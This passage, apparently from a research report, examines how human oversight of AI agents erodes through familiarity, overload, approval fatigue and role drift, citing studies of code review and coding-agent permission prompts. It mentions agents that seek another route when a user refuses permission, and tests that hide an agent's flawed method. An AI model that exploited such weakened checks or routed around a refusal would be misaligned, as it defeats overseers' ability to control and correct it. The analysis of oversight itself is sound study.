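The Beim report became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed after about seven months. According to CU Times, she claimed that she had lost her job for following its recommendations when the Fed itself was not. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, and a federal court dismissed the suit in 2014. That September, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from her secret recordings of meetings.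 In one extract, after a meeting about a deal that troubled the examiners, a Fed employee worried that pressing Goldman too hard might discourage it from disclosing such things in future.

That exchange shows an examiner weighing a bank's cooperation against a finding, the trade-off Beim described. It doesn't show how long the habit took to form. The recordings also come from one bank and one employee, who was in a dispute with her employer, so they illustrate Beim's account but are a weak test of it.

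The Senate held a hearing two months later. According to the opening remarks in *Senate Hearing 113-570*, the New York Fed seemed to be back to "business as usual" despite the new powers Congress had given the Federal Reserve after the crisis. By then the Federal Reserve had created a single programme to supervise the largest banks across the whole system. When the programme was seven years old, Congress's audit office said that the Federal Reserve Board should do more to prevent capture and criticised it for lacking a risk-management framework that might do so, American Banker reports. Another plan to keep banks from winning over their regulators died under the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg News. None of this produced a before-and-after measurement of how easily examiners were swayed.

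### Resident inspectors and the ten-year limit

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, limits how many years a resident inspector can spend at one plant, and it has repeatedly raised the limit. In 1997 it was five years. The agency's staff thought the limit appeared to have helped keep inspectors objective, but they were already planning to try seven years. The limit later became seven, and in September 2025 the commissioners approved ten.

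The commissioners extended the seven-year limit on inspectors' postings because the posts are hard to fill. Safford (2025) cites "continued difficulty in staffing" in *Staff Requirements*. Hanson, a commissioner who voted for the change, points out in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2025) that the old limit forced inspectors to move at least every seven years. Neither document offers evidence that an inspector stays objective for ten years. The commissioners ordered a later assessment of the effect on recruitment and retention, so the change could be judged a success without anyone checking whether inspectors find less in their ninth year than in their second.

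The agency is gradually adding the limit to its manuals. In June 2026, NRC's *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-028* (2026) applied it to resident inspectors at facilities that process nuclear fuel and added guidance on their objectivity. In late August, the general chapter on inspectors' objectivity was still the March 2025 edition, according to NRC's *Inspection Manual Table of Contents* (2026).

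Resident inspectors at fuel facilities must also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, and a new resident normally overlaps with the old one for about three months (NRC, 2026). The week away reminds inspectors how other sites operate, so they are less likely to treat their own plant's habits as the standard. During the overlap, the new inspector learns about the plant from the outgoing one, but may also pick up that inspector's view of which problems are worth raising.

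These rules depend on an agency having enough staff and applying them consistently. In 2025 the NRC gave itself a red rating, the worst, on its measure "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". It blamed the government shutdown at the end of the year and expects to recover in 2026. Staffing also fell below 90 percent at seven resident offices. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported on an investigation into inconsistent guidance about residents' tours and objectivity.

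The NRC has embedded inspectors at nuclear plants for decades and limits how long each one stays. Its programme doesn't show which limit is right, because the agency has chosen its limits by weighing objectivity against experience and staffing, without a published comparison of what inspectors find early and late in a tour.

### What a newcomer doesn't know

The best evidence against rotating overseers comes from financial auditing. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) compared American companies by how long the same firm had audited them. They judged the quality of the accounts by the estimates in them, which managers can use to flatter results. Quality was lower in the auditor's second and third years than in its fourth to eighth, and it didn't decline when the auditor had stayed for nine years or more. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in an audit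 firm's first three years with a client, and found no increase when the firm had stayed a long time.

Early failures may happen because a new auditor doesn't yet know the business and has to rely on what managers say about it. They may also happen because companies don't change auditors at random. A company with something to hide may look for a new auditor, or its old auditor may resign, and the new firm then starts with a worse client. Early failures would follow even if the new auditors were just as competent as the old ones.

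These studies also measure how long an audit firm has kept a client, but capture happens to individual people. A firm can keep a client for twenty years while changing the partner in charge several times. Carey and Simnett (2006) found that audit partners in Australia who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that the client might not survive. Together, the results suggest keeping the knowledge within the organisation while changing the person who makes the judgement.

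The factory audits support a similar distinction, between experience of the work and familiarity with a site. Auditors with more years in the job reported more violations, although each extra year added less than the one before. Training helped too. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the firm's courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. But auditors who had been to the same factory before found slightly less as a result. A company that rotates its overseers can therefore, in principle, keep the benefit of their experience in the job.

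An agency that rotates its inspectors has to send them where their experience applies. A former instructor at the NRC's training centre, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, recalls teaching a new employee about boiling water reactors after the man had spent 30 years working on pressurized ones. Another student, just out of college, did well on the same course, and the agency promptly sent him to a plant with a pressurized water reactor. Neither would have known the plant's managers for long, but each would have depended on plant staff to explain things that a better-matched inspector already knew.

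### What carries over to teams with AI agents

The direction of these findings probably applies to a reviewer of AI agents. In kitchens and on loan desks alike, attention fades with repetition, and people who share a workplace come to share a view of what is normal. The sizes of the effects don't carry over, because only 285 of the 4,767 device inspections were an investigator's third or later visit to a plant, while the reviewer on the loan desk makes 300 decisions a day beside the same colleagues. Nobody knows how many weeks on the desk correspond to a second visit. Bank examiners and resident inspectors had the same daily contact as this reviewer, but the evidence about them is mostly interviews, recordings and staff judgements.

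The largest difference is that AI agents change faster. A nuclear plant changes little in five years, so what an inspector learns about it stays useful. A company can replace an agent's model overnight, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools, and the reviewer may not hear about it. What the reviewer knows about how the agent fails then goes out of date. A reviewer who learned that the previous version often misread joint accounts may keep checking joint accounts while the new version makes a different mistake, much as returning auditors may look again where they found problems before.

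Software updates can make a reviewer's knowledge of the agent outdated, which weakens the argument that rotation wastes knowledge. The argument still applies to knowledge of lending law, the bank's customers and the team's ways of working, which change slowly and take a newcomer time to learn. After a few updates, a long-serving reviewer may have lost much of the expertise that justified the long stay but kept their friendships with colleagues.

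Frequent updates also make it harder to tell whether the reviewer has become more lenient or the agent has improved. If objections fall by half in the month after a new model arrives, either could be the cause. If the company also changes the reviewer that month, comparing the new reviewer with the old one shows very little. Teams with AI agents have an advantage over plant inspectors if they keep complete logs, because the company can give the same recorded proposals to the familiar reviewer and to a newcomer and see which ones each would have stopped. Jin and Lee had to approximate that comparison statistically, because two inspectors never saw the same kitchen on the same day.

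## How workload and output targets turn review into approval

Even a new reviewer with no friends on the team can end up approving nearly everything, because there is too much to read. Suppose a reviewer checks 40 changes a day and spends 10 minutes on each, which takes 400 minutes of an eight-hour day. The team then adopts AI agents and sends 80 changes a day. Reviewing these at the same pace would take more than 13 hours. If the reviewer still has only 400 minutes, each change gets 5 minutes.

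The reviewer can spend 10 minutes on each change and let the rest wait. By Friday evening, 200 changes are waiting, which would take another full week to read, and colleagues can't finish their own work. The reviewer can instead skim, which may be sensible. Spending 20 minutes on each of the ten riskiest changes leaves just under three minutes for each of the other seventy, and this could well catch more problems than spending five minutes on every change. The reviewer can also let software do some of the checking, but then someone has to decide what the software may approve by itself.

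Objecting takes more time than approving, because the reviewer has to explain the objection, discuss it with the author and read the revised version. Suppose this takes 20 minutes. A reviewer who objects to eight of the 80 changes spends 160 minutes on them and has 3 minutes 20 seconds for each of the others, while a reviewer who objects to none has 5 minutes for each. On the loan desk, where the reviewer had 96 seconds per proposal, questioning one freeze for 20 minutes uses up the time for a dozen other proposals. The workload therefore pushes reviewers towards approval even if everyone on the team wants careful review.

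Overload becomes capture when a reviewer comes to regard a five-minute glance as a review and keeps working that way after the queue has shortened. A reviewer who still believes ten minutes is right, but keeps spending five when there is time for ten, has also been captured, because their conduct has shifted towards the team's interests.

### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed record of such a doubling comes from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026)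 analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. They found little sign that developers were padding the count. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so reviewers had more pull requests to read and typically more code in each.

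The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled, much as in the invented example. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
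| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. People also commented on more pull requests, about 65 compared with 39, because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

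A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding no problems. However, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reviewers would have less to say about cleaner code, so cleaner code is a less likely explanation for silent approvals of AI-written changes.

The AI-labelled changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge, without more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret the delay as a bottleneck, with AI speeding up the writing while human review capacity stays limited. They are cautious about the comparison because the company didn't attach its AI label at random, and the labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

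Across the whole company, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge at the peak in 2025, and then the figure fell. Among pull requests on which a person had commented, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Careful review therefore remained slower than before, and the company recovered its pace by sending fewer changes through it.

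### What the flat merge and revert rates show

The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they also opened more new features, by nearly the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

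The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it also depends on how strict reviewers are. If the code got worse and reviewers became more lenient, the rate could stay the same. In fact it fell from 91 to 85 percent. Reviewers may have stopped more bad changes, or authors may have abandoned more pull requests because each attempt now took so little effort.

Reverts are better evidence, since they come after the review. If hurried reviewers had let through many changes that broke the product, developers would have had to undo them. The figures support He and colleagues' conclusion that quality didn't suddenly drop. The figures are also what we would expect if AI tools were a good substitute for the human reviews they replaced.

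The revert figures don't rule out a slower decline. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and the share of pull requests that were reverted fell only because the number of pull requests rose faster. A revert also depends on someone noticing the fault and tracing it to a particular change, which is harder when fewer people have read the code. Some faults take years to matter, such as an unexploited security hole or code that nobody can maintain. The share of AI-written changes rose fastest after November 2025, so problems with many of them had only a few months to appear before the study ended.

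The company was a favourable place for AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Its reviewers were mostly developers reading one another's code. An overseer with a separate duty might resist pressure to approve for longer, or might give in sooner if everyone could see that the whole delay was the overseer's fault.

### What reviewers report and what open-source records show

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed another 2,590. In the survey, 41 percent felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35 percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Forty-seven percent said they fell short of their own standard more often than before AI-assisted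 coding, while 19 percent said they did so less often. More than half found review more draining than before.

Some of the pressure came from managers who expected AI to speed everything up, some from reviewers themselves, who didn't want to hold up their colleagues, and some from authors. One interviewee said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review." Few authors would say this directly to a reviewer. They ask for a quick look instead, which amounts to a lenient review when the queue is long enough.

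Skimming works best when a reviewer knows where to look. Another interviewee used to read less closely when the author had a good record. But when AI might have written a change, the interviewee could no longer tell how far the author had engaged with it, so every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. The reviewer lost their main way of saving time while the queue was growing.

AI review tools didn't solve the problem. Of those surveyed, 78 percent said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said that it had made them faster, but people who had used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who hadn't. Newman and colleagues suspect this is because overloaded reviewers are the ones who turn to AI. Nearly half of respondents worried, at least half the time, that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI.

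Only 9 percent of the people invited gave usable answers, and annoyed reviewers may have been more likely to respond. The survey also didn't show decline on every measure, as respondents reported no clear change in how often colleagues merged pull requests that the respondents had wanted to review first.

These accounts can be checked against public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined 2,135 open-source repositories, the shared folders that hold a project's code, from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. It compared early 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the nine months to June 2026. In the later period, people reviewed about 80 percent of merged pull requests that had no detectable AI involvement, a rate similar to that in 2024. The monthly rate for pull requests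 with traceable AI use was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

That gap nearly disappears when the average is calculated differently. The figures above count every pull request equally, so a few repositories that merge thousands of them have a large influence. Bodkin and colleagues also averaged the review rates of individual repositories, giving more weight to those with more core contributors. In February 2026, by the simple count, people had reviewed 62 percent of AI-assisted pull requests and 80 percent of the others. The weighted rates were 75 and 76 percent. In April, the weighted rate was slightly higher for AI-assisted pull requests than for the others.

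Both averages are correct. The simple count gives the chance that a person checked any particular AI-assisted change, which matters to someone who runs the software. The weighted average is the better guide to whether projects treat AI's work differently, and on the whole they don't. The missing reviews seem to be concentrated in repositories with many pull requests and few people to read them. Similarly, at the customer-support company, AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Reviewers under pressure seem to give less attention to the whole queue, including the changes that people wrote.

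The busiest accounts got the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30 percent by the spring of 2026, although the decline was smaller among repositories that were active throughout. The researchers chose these accounts by volume alone and didn't establish how much they used AI. Some may have submitted routine updates that needed little review.

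In pull requests that people did review, comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36 percent of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 percent for the others. This suggests that reviewers read less carefully, but the line counts include automatically generated files, and AI may also write wordier code. Both could lower the number of comments per line even if reviewers read just as carefully as before.

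### Approval fatigue

Coding agents create another queue by asking permission for single steps, such as running a command or changing a file, and these requests lead to approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent.

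A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If 10 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

A better test uses commands that researchers already know are dangerous. According to the blog of Hyrax, a software vendor that reported Anthropic's results, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which judges each command without asking the user, stopped 89 percent.

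Fatigue may explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, but it can't explain why fresh testers missed five in six dangerous commands. Part of the reason may be that the requests don't give users enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that they show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Among 290 incident reports, the paper counts 105 in which the user's review contributed to the problem. In 80 of these the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Some reports are in both groups. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often that happens.

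Anthropic used its results to justify letting the classifier replace most of these requests by default, and reports that business customers who do so merge about 25 percent more pull requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the testers may have clicked faster than people would with their own files at stake. Even so, 13.6 percent is less than half the rate assumed for the captured reviewer in the invented table at the start, so that table may overstate how well human overseers perform.

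Users sometimes approve an agent's requests because they are in a hurry, not because they trust it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. According to the paper, agents are also designed to look for another way to proceed when a user refuses permission. A refusal can therefore lead to another request, which gives the user more to read than if they had approved the first one.

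Approval fatigue and capture need different remedies. A decline within one session may disappear after a night's sleep, in which case shorter shifts and fewer requests would help. The decline is lasting only if the user starts the next morning at 5 percent, which the test didn't measure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also notes that experienced users of coding agents tend to replace step-by-step approval with other habits. Their approvals alone are therefore a poor guide to how closely they watch.

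### Two cases from health insurance

American health insurers had people signing off on software's conclusions before AI agents were common. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news site STAT published an investigation of the tool. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm had projected.

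One percent of a projected 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee would miss it by allowing a single extra day. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee would have to make up for one patient's extra days by shortening another patient's stay. Either way, even an employee who had plenty of time and saw that the projection was wrong would have had a reason to follow it.

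Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth the same month. They also allege that naviHealth disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the projections. Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran naviHealth, rejects the accusation. In a statement quoted in the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, it says the tool is a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. Optum says coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

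No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*). In August the parties were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and the motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). In that filing, the plaintiffs argue that their premiums paid for a promised claims review, and that they wouldn't have paid as much had they known nH Predict would replace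 it.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match a diagnosis on Cigna's list, and the doctors signed off on the denials in batches. The denials took about 100 hours in total, whereas spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000. Nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so on these figures the doctors weren't reviewing the software's conclusions, whatever they thought of it.

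Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the system sped up payment for routine claims and that nobody lost care because of it, since the review took place after treatment. Patients sued in California that summer. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead.

### Too little time, or a penalty for saying no

If the reports are accurate, Cigna's doctors had no time to disagree with the software, while naviHealth's staff had a target that discouraged them from disagreeing. Both arrangements produce many approvals, but in different ways. Too much work mainly makes the reviewer less likely to notice a fault. A penalty for overrides leaves the reviewer able to notice a fault but less likely to act on it. Over time, the penalty may also affect the reviewer's judgement, since beliefs tend to follow actions.

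If the lender halved the loan reviewer's queue, a reviewer who was only short of time should start to question more freezes. One whose bonus depends on agreeing with the agent would read each case more carefully but keep approving. Hiring a second reviewer would therefore help if the problem is time, but would largely waste money if the problem is the bonus.

It is also easier to establish who is responsible for a target than for an overloaded queue. Somebody has to set a target, usually in writing, and a court can order the company to produce the document. A queue can become overloaded without anyone deciding that it should, as each colleague sends the reviewer a few more cases than last month.

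The mandate to double output didn't mention overrides, but it counted only merged pull requests, so a reviewer who rejected one lowered a colleague's score. Newman and colleagues interviewed a developer who mentioned similar pressure to merge three pull requests a week. At the customer-support company, the volume of work probably affected review more than the announcement of the mandate did. Output barely changed when the mandate began, and rose as each developer took up AI and kept using it. But because the mandate applied to everyone at once, the records can't show whether it also made reviewers more lenient.

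A target for review speed penalises overrides even if nobody intends it to. In the arithmetic at the start, a reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each approval and objects to nothing finishes all 80 changes in the day. A reviewer who objects to eight, spending 20 minutes on each, has time for only 48 approvals, which makes 56 reviews in total. On a dashboard that counts completed reviews, the more careful reviewer looks 30 percent less productive.

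## How the overseer's role drifts

Role drift is a gradual change in what an overseer does while their title and formal duties stay the same. A heavy review queue speeds it up, but it can also happen to a reviewer who has enough time and wants to do the job well, because each change makes the team's work go more smoothly.

Ruth is an invented reviewer on the loan desk. The table follows her for eighteen months.

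| Month | What Ruth does | What the check has lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads each proposal and approves or rejects it | Nothing yet |
| 3 | Corrects faulty proposals herself and approves the result | A record of the agent's mistakes |
| 6 | Helps write the plan the agent follows when it judges an account | A reviewer who had no part in the plan |
| 9 | Checks proposals against that plan | Anyone who questions the plan |
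| 12 | Lets all freezes after two missed payments through as a class | A look at the individual case |
| 18 | Signs a monthly statement that a person reviewed every freeze | An accurate account of who reviewed what |

Nearly every step has a good reason. Fixing a faulty proposal is quicker than sending it back, and nobody knows the agent's mistakes better than Ruth, so the team wants her help with the plan. By month 18, her job description still has not changed.

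Researchers have studied some of these steps separately, mostly among software developers, but no study here follows an overseer through all of them. Developers usually run the agents they check, so they start out closer to the work than Ruth did.

### Repairing the work and helping to plan it

The log records Ruth's rejections but not the corrections she makes before approving a proposal. If she corrects 20 of the day's 300 proposals and approves all 300, her manager sees 300 approvals and no sign that the agent made mistakes, which seems to justify reviewing less.

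Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in summer 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four forms of oversight work. Developers set limits before the agent started, for example by listing what it must never delete. They also planned the task with the agent, occasionally watched it run, and reviewed the result. Some were heavily involved in the planning, and one wrote the crux of the code personally whenever the agent kept missing the point.

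Planning saves effort later because reviewing an agent's code is hard work. Developers felt they had to reread everything after each fix they requested, because the agent might also have changed something elsewhere. One who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out the agent's code. Planning can also catch faults that a later review would miss, such as the agent's improper inference in the lending example.

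The drawback is that an overseer who helps with the plan becomes one of its authors.

### Checking a plan one helped to write

Accountants' ethics codes call this danger the self-review threat: the risk that accountants won't properly evaluate an earlier judgement, their own or that of someone else in their firm, when their current work relies on it. The Independence Standards Board included both self-review and familiarity in its list of five threats. The standard example is an auditor who keeps a client's books and then audits them. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors of listed companies from keeping those companies' books, even if the auditors are honest.

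Pride makes people reluctant to find fault with their own work, but even a reviewer without it would overlook the same things in review that she overlooked in planning. Suppose Ruth suggested that the agent treat two missed payments in a row as a sign of trouble, and didn't think of borrowers whose payments fail because they have just changed banks. When one of those borrowers comes up, she confirms the two missed payments and approves the freeze. A newcomer might ask why the payments stopped. In the model of seeing, judging and acting, helping with the plan makes Ruth quicker to see when the agent departs from it, but less likely to judge the plan itself faulty.

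It also muddles the evidence about the agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. The team debated how much of the method to put in the agent's instructions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that credit for a success would belong to whoever had written them. Ruth's team has the same problem but hasn't debated it. After month 6 the agent's good results are partly Ruth's work, but her colleagues will probably credit the agent and want to give it more freedom.

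In the laboratory, a correct result can also hide a bad method. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used a single fly to represent the whole group, when it should have worked out an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent would have passed. The team found the error only by going back through the agent's steps.

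Another error was even harder to see. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible. Ryo, the lead researcher, used graphs to check quickly that an analysis made sense. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate, but they still alternate on the graph when every label is off by one frame.

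These scientists had advantages that Ruth lacked. They were looking for failures, on tasks they had designed themselves, and nobody was waiting for an approval. They weren't supervising live work, so the fieldwork can't show how an overseer's habits change on the job. It does show that checking results alone would have let a wrong method through, even with experts checking.

Busy overseers nevertheless fall back on checking results. Several of the 17 developers treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, so they didn't read the code. Many treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, and one argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. But if the agent also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code. Others skimmed, or trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer released a feature written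 in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

It is unclear how common these shortcuts are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality. They had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they rarely watched an agent as it worked. The researchers also interviewed each developer only once, so the study can't show whether developers who skim now used to read everything.

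### Approving whole classes of action

New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions behind them, according to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026). But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

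Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Its later figures offer some support. Users approve almost every request to take a single action, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. They seem to give more attention to decisions that shape the rest of the work.

The same numbers can be read in other ways. Someone who has run 750 sessions presumably likes the agent, and may have trusted it from the start. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often and need more interruptions. And a user who rejects a plan may just want something different, so the rejection doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous command.

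Real coding sessions support that last doubt. In *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted or corrected the agent on 50.2 percent of prompts, which suggests they had not become passive. They corrected it about as often when it wrote all the code. Yet that code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent may not account for the whole gap. Still, users can frequently correct problems they can see, such as a misplaced button, and miss security vulnerabilities.

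People who carefully check one part of an agent's work often don't check another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code, so even a careful code review can miss it. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

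Standing permissions go further, because the user decides once about actions that haven't happened yet. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request. According to Anthropic, many of these rules allow practically anything. Ruth grants a standing permission in month 12. Until then she could approve a bad freeze by misreading it, but now a freeze can go through without her reading it.

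### Whether this is decline or sensible adaptation

The closest evidence on how individual reviewers change comes from public software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so. Approval of pull requests written by people fell on the same projects over roughly the same months, so the reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general.

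Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, they may have yielded to the pressure of a growing backlog, or they may have begun to approve by reflex. Yu and colleagues lean towards reflex combined with a growing workload, mainly because reviewers also wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, so comments would fall as approvals rose under any of the three explanations. The study also has no measure of code quality, and the companies behind the main agents updated them during the period, so reviewers may have been right to approve more.

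In the interview study, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu call the developers' shortcuts "necessary adaptations" to agents that produce more than anyone can read, but Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi, cite the same shortcuts as evidence that people's ability to oversee is diminishing. Both descriptions can be true of the same developer at different times.

Suppose 200 of Ruth's 300 daily proposals are freezes after two missed payments, and one in 1,000 of these is wrong, compared with three in 100 of the others. If she reads every proposal, she has 96 seconds for each. Letting the 200 through unread is good oversight in this case, because about one wrong freeze a week would get through and she would have nearly five minutes for each of the other 100 proposals, which contain about three faults a day.

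Then the company updates the agent, and two in 100 of the freezes Ruth doesn't read are wrong. Four customers a day now wrongly lose access to their money, but nothing changes on her screen. Her decision not to read them was right when she made it, but it became a failure of oversight because she had no way to learn that the error rate had risen. If she read just ten of the 200 each day, she would find a wrong one about once a week.

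Moving from approval to monitoring therefore makes sense if the overseer can still see enough to notice a change, can step in before the harm is done, and goes back to reading cases when something looks wrong. Developers seem to want much the same. In the survey of 203, more than half of the answers about what would persuade people to give agents more autonomy were requests for firm limits, visible actions or actions that can be undone. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred the agent to check in at important milestones.

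Whether an action can be undone matters most on the loan desk. A developer who notices a bad change an hour later can usually restore the old code. Ruth can also unfreeze an account after an hour, but by then the borrower's rent payment may have bounced.

### How a whole team stops noticing

Ruth's colleagues see her role change and raise no objection. Two studies of disasters explain how competent people can let this happen.

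The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The engineers had expected no damage to the seals, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They studied the problem, decided the margin of safety was sufficient and kept flying. When the damage came back on later flights, they studied it again and accepted a little more, partly because every shuttle had returned safely. On the evening before the last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying because of the cold weather. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's own managers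 withdrew the advice.

Vaughan found that these people had mostly followed the rules. They used a formal procedure each time they accepted a risk, so nobody felt reckless. On Ruth's desk, the first wrong freeze in the unread class would probably lead to a meeting. The team would apologise to the customer, note that the error rate was low and carry on. By the tenth wrong freeze, people might be calling it "the usual bank-switching thing". A new colleague would learn the phrase as part of the job and have no earlier standard to compare it with.

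Vaughan's account is limited by hindsight. Engineers accept small departures from a design all the time, and most of them never matter. A study that starts from an explosion can show how that acceptance grew, but a team can't use it to identify which of today's departures is dangerous.

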